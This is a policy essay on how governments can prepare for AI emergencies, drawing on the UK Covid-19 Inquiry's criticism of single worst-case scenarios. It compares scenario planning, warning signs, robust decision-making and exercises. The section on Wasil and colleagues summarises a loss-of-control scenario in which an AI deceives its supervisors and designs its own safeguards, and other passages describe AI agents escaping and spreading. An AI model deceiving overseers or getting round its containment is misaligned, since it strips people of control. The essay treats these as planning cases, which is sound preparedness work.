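The two surveys share contributors. Greg Sadler, who led the Australian survey, is one of the Delphi study's many co-authors, and Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, contributed to the Australian one. The surveys' agreement that AI risks are serious is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

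### What a ranking leaves out

A government could rank risks perfectly by expected harm and still not know where to spend its money, because the largest risk may be one that nobody knows how to reduce, while a smaller one may have a cheap remedy. Cox made this point about risk matrices in general.

Suppose a government has £100 million to spend on one of two risks. The first is the scenario with a 0.1% chance of 840,000 deaths. The best available measure would lower that chance by a hundredth, to 0.099%, which avoids about 8 expected deaths. The second is a disaster with a 24% chance of happening that would kill 200 people. Halving that chance avoids 24 expected deaths, about three times as many, even though this is the smaller risk. If researchers found a way to cut the chance of the larger disaster by a tenth for the same price, spending the money there would avoid more deaths, although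 the ranking of the two risks would not have changed.

A risk can also rank low because of money already spent on preventing it. Dam collapse is unlikely partly because engineers inspect the dams, and a minister who cut inspections because the risk ranked low would make a collapse more likely. Likewise, if developers' safeguards have kept the number of serious AI incidents down, a low score is a reason to keep the safeguards, because removing them could raise the risk.

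The Delphi study partly addresses this by asking for a second set of estimates that assume governments and companies take pragmatic measures. Under that assumption, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyber attacks; the concentration of power; inequality and unemployment; and environmental harm. The chance of catastrophe from competitive races fell from 16.6% to below 10%. These estimates are still opinions, but they are more useful than the original ranking for deciding what to do. The main information missing is the cost of the measures, which matters because halving a risk is a bargain at £10 million but may not be at £10 billion.

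Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that experts disagree too much about the future of AI for a ranking of AI risks by likelihood and impact to guide preparation. They instead rank the capabilities a government might need, such as the ability to contain an AI system that is already in use. For each crisis scenario, they consider whether a capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how effective it would be and how much it might harm third parties.

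The last rating covers the harm that a response could cause, which the British matrix omits. Shutting down a data centre might end an AI incident but also cut off a hospital that relies on it. A government that prepared only for the highest-ranked danger could acquire a power that does more harm than it prevents.

In a trial of the method, the capabilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules that a cautious or a bold government might follow. If that result is sound, ministers could start on both before they agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of the scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems came first, qualifying in 32%.

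The researchers rightly treat these rankings as tentative. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most two people rated each one, and all the raters came from their own team. They also did not rate what the capabilities would cost, so a Treasury official could not yet use the results to choose between a plan for containing AI agents and a new flood barrier.

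## One worst case or several scenarios

Governments that can't rank AI risks with confidence still have to prepare for them. They can write one worst case for each risk, as Britain mostly does, or plan for several scenarios. The Covid-19 pandemic provides the best evidence of the weaknesses of a single worst case.

### The pandemic scenarios of 2014, 2016 and 2019

Before 2020, British officials had two scenarios for infectious disease, one for pandemic flu and one for a smaller outbreak of another new infection. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry compared the two scenarios' figures in its first report.

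| Assessment | Flu: deaths | Flu: casualties | New infection: deaths | New infection: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The death tolls in the two 2019 scenarios differ by a factor of 4,100, and officials had no scenario in between. Even with lockdowns and vaccines, Covid-19 had killed roughly 211,000 people in the UK by early 2023, about a thousand times as many as in the smaller scenario and a quarter as many as in the larger one.

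The health department based the smaller scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003. Its expert committee had called a new infection "likely" but warned that nobody could yet estimate the impact. By using SARS anyway, the department implied that a new disease other than flu would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. The assessments from 2008 to 2019 referred to a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for it, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, and it was not convinced that a national plan had ever existed.

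Officials made opposite assumptions about the response in the two scenarios. For flu, they assumed no countermeasures, because they couldn't predict how well any would work. For the new infection, they assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak. Nobody asked whether contact tracing on a much larger scale could stop a pandemic. Hancock told the Inquiry that planners had accepted mass illness as inevitable, which he called a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed. He believed that planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

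The Inquiry found that the assessment had little connection with strategy. Officials had estimated how many people would fall ill but had not worked out what testing, tracing and isolation would require. The Inquiry wanted planners to identify the capabilities a risk calls for, then reassess the risk in light of the capabilities that already exist. A country that can test and trace at scale, for example, faces a smaller risk from the same virus.

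The assessment also left out the harm a response could do. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. In 2022 a government board called the lack of a full risk assessment for such measures "a significant gap".

The Inquiry rejected the claim, made by several witnesses and departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that another coronavirus outbreak could happen. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, offered the better defence that her team did not have the capacity to write multiple pandemic scenarios. But a single extra scenario, for a coronavirus that spread as easily as flu, would have covered most of what was missing.

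### How ministers used the worst case in 2020

The Independent reported Hancock's evidence to MPs that as early as 31 January 2020, Cobra, the government's emergencies committee, approved a planning assumption of 820,000 deaths. Officials had based it on the 1918 flu pandemic. A later briefing, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, lowered the number to 520,000 and stressed that it was for planning and "not a prediction". Both figures were based on the assumption that about half the population would fall ill. The number fell mainly because the assumed death rate among those people was cut from 2.5% to about 1.6%.

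Heather Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. All four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population might be infected in the reasonable worst case, but they did not act urgently enough. Mark Sedwill, then the cabinet secretary, said the government had concentrated too much on how likely the worst case was and too little on what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

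Using a single scenario makes this mistake more likely. A minister who thinks the worst case will probably not happen has no description of milder outcomes, some of which could still be disastrous. The worst case also contained no trigger, such as a number of hospital admissions at which ministers would impose restrictions. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* quoted the Inquiry as finding that ministers "failed to grasp" the difference between forecasts and scenario modelling. After swine flu, Hine had warned about much the same confusion.

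Hallett cited evidence that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Critics quoted by GB News replied that many people had already cut their travel and social contact before the lockdown, and that the estimate itself came from a scenario exercise. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact figure. But the finding that governments wasted February doesn't depend on that figure, because they could have used the month to prepare tests and plan restrictions.

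### The recommendation and the government's response

The Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and instead assess a wider range of scenarios, consider prevention, and study how several emergencies might make one another worse. It added in its second report that planners should consider the short and long term at the same time (passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

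Much of this came from the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment method for the Cabinet Office and reported in September 2021. The Academy wanted a range of scenarios for every risk. It also thought likelihood "should not be the main driver for prioritisation", because assessors can't estimate it with high confidence for every risk. It wanted officials to give priority instead to risks with a large impact for which the country is badly prepared. The Academy found that assessors did not always state what response their scenarios assumed, and that the method did not fully account for connections between risks.

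Taking likelihood out of the ranking would help with AI, where experts' estimates of likelihood differ enormously. But officials would then have no simple way to shorten the list, because the country is badly prepared for nearly every very large disaster. They would need another criterion, such as how much a given sum of money would improve preparedness.

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single worst case. It said departments already had to produce varied scenarios when they assessed a risk's impact, and promised to make these variations more prominent and to state assumptions about the response more clearly. But it kept the reasonable worst case as "the appropriate benchmark" for general response capabilities, and said that by 2026 it would test the Academy's approach based on preparedness.

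The UK government has moved more slowly on this recommendation than on some others. In July 2025 it said it had finished its work on ministerial committees and annual statements to Parliament, but a review of the assessment method was not due to begin until late that year. In March 2026 it published its response to the Inquiry's second report and promised to track its commitments on a public dashboard. The register of July 2026 still uses reasonable worst cases. Its entries include short passages on variations, but these don't give the number of boats or beds each variation would require.

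### Which lessons apply to AI

The Inquiry's criticism of using one scenario to represent a whole class of risks also applies to AI. A scenario based on the CrowdStrike outage could not represent every digital emergency, just as a flu scenario could not represent every pandemic.

The lesson about prevention is even more relevant to AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a government can inspect the places where a dangerous system might originate, whereas it can't inspect every animal that might carry a new virus. An AI entry that assumed no preventive action, as the flu scenario did, would leave out some of the most useful measures.

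The Inquiry's argument about foreseeability is harder to apply to AI. Covid-19 resembled known diseases, and health planners can list the main ways any disease spreads. The health department is writing a response plan for respiratory diseases, and plans will follow for diseases spread through food and water, blood and sex, contact, and carriers such as insects. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI could cause an emergency, so even a varied set of AI scenarios might not include the one that happens.

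### Several scenarios for one risk

The smallest change is to keep the register but give each major risk several scenarios. The risk's owner lists the features that would change the response, varies them, and writes a scenario for each combination that needs a different plan. Planners then check their capabilities against all the scenarios. Switzerland uses a simple version of this with three levels of severity, but other features can vary too.

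For an incident involving AI agents, the owner might vary how fast the agent spreads, whether its developer can help, and whether essential services depend on the affected computers. With two values for each feature, there are eight combinations. Three could be enough:

- an agent spreads slowly through ordinary businesses, and its developer helps to find it;
- an agent spreads within hours through systems that hospitals use, and its developer helps;
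- an agent built on a freely downloadable model spreads within hours, and no developer can recognise or disable all the copies.

The last scenario is the worst, but a plan written only for it might leave out calling the developer, which is the quickest remedy in the other two. Each scenario should also list the preventive measures it assumes, so readers can see what would change if those measures failed.

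Combining five features with two values each would produce 32 scenarios for one risk, and even four scenarios for each of the register's 95 risks would produce 380. Hammond's objection about capacity would then be fair. Officials could limit the extra work to the risks with the highest impact scores and to new, poorly understood risks.

### Five British futures for AI in 2030

Exploratory scenarios are less tied to a particular emergency. Scenario writers identify the most important uncertainties, choose different outcomes for each and combine them into coherent descriptions of the future. Readers then test a policy against every future, usually without deciding which is most likely.

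The Government Office for Science used this approach for AI in 2023. It produced five scenarios for 2030 by varying how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI.** Highly capable but unpredictable models become openly available. Skilled users achieve a lot with them, but accidents and attacks become more serious.
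- **AI Disrupts the Workforce.** Large technology companies control capable but fairly narrow systems. Businesses automate many jobs, and the public turns against AI.
- **AI "Wild West".** Many companies, criminals and states run moderately capable systems. Authorities struggle with the volume and variety of misuse.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge.** One company releases a system that appears to have general intelligence. The economy benefits, but people worry that nobody can test the system fully and that it might get around its safeguards.
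- **AI Disappoints.** Progress slows, businesses find AI hard to use and investors look elsewhere.

Policymakers were meant to use the scenarios to test their plans and discuss what future they wanted. The scenarios leave out most new government policies so that a team can add its own and ask what would change.

Suppose British planners rely on calling the developer whenever an AI agent escapes. This could work in the workforce scenario, where a few large companies control the technology. It would probably fail in the Wild West, where some developers are criminals or hostile states, and in the first scenario, where people run open models without the developer's involvement. In the knife-edge scenario, the plan would depend on one company's cooperation. Planners would learn that they also need a way to work through cloud providers, even though none of the five scenarios describes an emergency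 in detail.

Some of the five scenarios have held up better than others. AI has advanced so fast since 2023 that "AI Disappoints" already looks far too pessimistic about progress. A team that had planned only for the average of the five would have been badly surprised. Because AI changes so quickly, officials need to revise scenarios about it much more often than scenarios about, say, an ageing population.

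### Planning by capability and warning sign

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed a procedure that starts with an emergency and ends with a list of missing capabilities. They applied it to the American government in five steps.

1. Identify a threat to national security.
2. Describe a plausible scenario, including the conditions that make it easier or harder to stop.
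3. Work out how the government could detect it.
4. Work out how the government could prevent it or respond.
5. Identify the gaps.

The loss-of-control scenario begins inside a company where one generation of AI has made AI research two to three times as fast. The next generation makes it ten times as fast, and tests suggest that this new system may soon be able to deceive the people supervising it. The safety team asks for a pause, but managers refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will overtake them. The system goes on to design many of the safeguards meant to contain it, and people gradually lose the ability to check its work.

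The researchers suggest that officials could detect this early by regularly interviewing staff at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly. Officials could also test models that companies use internally, require reports on planned training, and run a hotline for concerned employees with staff who understand AI. Within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government should halt the system's further development, secure its *weights* (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and bring together AI and security experts.

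The other two scenarios lead to different priorities. In the first, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights. The government can't recall copies once they have spread, so nearly all the useful work comes before the theft. In the second, people remove the safeguards from a publicly released model and use it to help make biological weapons. A planner who compared only the possible death tolls could miss how much the time left for action differs between these cases.

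Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that their particular AI takeover story is unlikely and that the wider scenario rests on disputed assumptions, including that AI could greatly accelerate AI research. These doubts matter less here than they would for a likelihood score, because interviews and secure weights would be useful in many other cases. The response after a warning is the weaker part, because a government needs legal power to halt a company's work, and officials need to agree beforehand which evidence would justify using it.

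A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose a government decides that AI agents become dangerous when they can complete cyber tasks that take a human 40 hours, and that this task length doubles every eight months. If the government needs a year to build a containment team, it has to start when agents can do tasks of about 14 hours, because task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year. If it needs two years, it has to start at five hours.

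Earlier triggers also produce more false alarms. A sensible plan would tie less disruptive actions, such as extra tests and staff training, to early signs and reserve more disruptive ones, such as halting development, for stronger evidence. Officials in February 2020 had a worst-case scenario but no staged plan of this kind.

### Robust decision-making

Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, developed *robust decision-making*, a method for people who disagree deeply about the future. Planners choose several possible plans without first agreeing on a forecast, and use a computer model to see how each plan performs in hundreds or thousands of futures. They then look for the conditions in which a plan fails, revise it and test it again. They aim for a plan that performs tolerably in most futures, even if some other plan would do better in any given one.

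A water agency in southern California used the method to test its long-term plan against climate change. The analysts found that the plan was most vulnerable when rainfall declined, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then monitor those conditions and prepare extra measures without choosing a single climate forecast.

An invented AI example shows the reasoning on a much smaller scale. A government can rely on its existing cyber plan, create a containment team with permanent links to developers and cloud companies, or prepare every essential service to run without computers. The table gives each option's total cost in millions of pounds in three futures. The last column gives the option's largest *regret*, the most it could cost above the cheapest option in the same future.

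| | Few incidents | Many small incidents | One severe incident | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cyber plan | 0 | 400 | 8,000 | 5,500 |
| Containment team | 50 | 150 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| Manual fallback | 1,500 | 1,550 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

A planner who considers only the severe incident will choose the manual fallback. The containment team has the smallest regret, because it is never more than £1 billion worse than the best choice.

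The officials don't need a precise probability either. If only the first and last futures are possible, the containment team has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of the severe incident is between about 1% and 59%. An official who thinks the chance is 2% and one who thinks it is 50% can therefore choose the same plan. They would need to resolve their disagreement only if someone made a serious case for a number outside that range.

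The method depends heavily on the model that generates the costs. Engineers understand fairly well how rain becomes drinking water, but nobody has a tested model of how an AI agent would spread through British networks. Thousands of simulated futures would mislead if they all shared the same mistaken assumption, for example that engineers can always recognise a copy of the agent. For AI, a small table that officials can argue about may be more useful than a large simulation.

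### Exercises

An exercise tests whether people can carry out a plan. Organisers choose what they want to test, write a timeline of events and release information to players in stages. The players make the decisions they would make in a real emergency. Observers record what went wrong, and the organisations then fix those problems and test again.

In Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic flu exercise, Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, had to decide whether to empty all intensive care beds so that the nurses could save more lives elsewhere. A planning figure could not have exposed this problem. Triggle reported in *Hunt recounts 'traumatic experience' of pandemic simulation* that Hunt refused to take part in the decision. He later recommended that doctors closer to the patients should make such choices.

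An AI exercise could include an equally difficult choice, such as a minister deciding at 2 a.m. whether to close a data centre that runs both hospital systems and copies of an AI agent. The exercise would show who has the power to close it, whether the hospitals could keep working with paper records, and whether anyone had the cloud company's phone number.

RAND has run similar exercises in the United States. In one described in 2025, participants played senior officials during a large cyber attack. They did not know at first whether a state, another group or AI agents were responsible. Practising under this uncertainty is useful because an official who wrongly blames a foreign government could cause an international crisis.

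Governments can find a gap through an exercise and still fail to close it. In February 2016, British health officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. Four years later, the country could not do either at scale. The Inquiry found that governments had not learned enough from such exercises.

The UK government scheduled Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise, for autumn 2025 and planned to run one large exercise a year from 2026 to 2030. It also planned to create *red teams*, groups that challenge a plan's assumptions. Reports on the large exercises may take up to 12 months to appear. That delay might be tolerable for flu, but a report on an AI exercise could by then describe systems that companies have already replaced.

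### The case for assuming the worst about AI

In July 2025 Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND argued in "America Should Assume the Worst About AI", published in *Foreign Affairs*, that events often determine a government's priorities. Crises including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine forced Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden to change their foreign policies. Officials could see many of the forces behind those crises but failed to plan for the most difficult ways they might unfold.

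Chorev and Predd think AI could surprise governments in the same way, though they don't claim to know how it will develop. They argue that leaders should prepare for hard cases whether or not they expect rapid progress, because ideas that look unnecessary today may seem obvious after a crisis. That is a good argument for exercises and contingency plans, which cost little if the crisis never comes.

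The argument for acting as though the worst case were true is weaker. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that after the 2001 attacks, Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted officials to treat even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Anyone who weighs costs against expected harm would then be willing to spend 100 times too much on that threat, leaving less money and attention for others.

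Extreme scenarios can also make dangerous responses look prudent. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the United States might nationalise advanced AI development and, if it could not reach an agreement with China, restrict China's access to computing power. They acknowledge that a race between the two countries could then leave scientists too little time to make the technology safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more broadly in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could concentrate power and make society more fragile, and that governments should prefer measures that make society resilient.

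The disagreement is smaller for some measures than for others. A hotline, an exercise and better network defences make sense on nearly every view of AI, and a government can end them if the danger fades. Nationalisation would be much harder to reverse and could itself do serious harm, so justifying it takes far more than a plausible story.

### Comparing the methods

The table gives a rough assessment of how well each method serves three tasks.

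| Method | Ranking risks | Sizing response capacity | Finding preventive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worst case | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Several scenarios | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Exploratory futures | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Capabilities and warning signs | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Robust decision-making | Poor | Good with a sound model | Good |
| Exercises | Poor | Fair | Fair |

A single worst case makes risks easier to rank because every risk owner follows the same instruction, but the ranking has all the problems of the risk matrix. Several scenarios keep that advantage only if officials agree which one to compare across risks. The other methods produce no common score. Robust decision-making, for example, can rank plans for dealing with AI, but it doesn't show whether AI is a larger danger than flooding.

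To decide how much capacity to build, planners eventually need a number of beds, engineers or generators. A single worst case gives them that number directly. With several scenarios, a minister has to choose how much of the range to prepare for, which is uncomfortable but more honest. Wasil and colleagues' method shows that a government needs people who can contain an AI system, but not whether it needs 20 or 200. An exercise can show that 20 were too few for one particular emergency.

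A single worst-case scenario is least useful for prevention, because it usually begins after the emergency has started. The capability method is probably the best choice for AI, since it directs attention to developers, tests and stolen model weights before anyone is hurt. Exploratory futures are better for finding slow changes that would undermine preventive measures, such as a shift from a few large developers to many small ones.

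The methods also differ in how long they take and how easy they are to use. A department can write one worst case in weeks, and a minister can understand it in a minute, but people easily mistake it for a forecast. With several scenarios, the work grows roughly in proportion to their number, and readers have to remember that none is the official prediction. Exploratory futures take months of workshops, and a hospital manager may still not know what to buy.

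Warning signs need permanent staff to check them, but responders find a clear trigger easy to follow. A full robust decision-making study can take specialists a year or more, and few ministers could explain how the model reached its answer. An exercise that runs for only days takes months to prepare. Exercises make a problem vivid to the people who have to solve it, but those people may then prepare too narrowly for the scenario they rehearsed.
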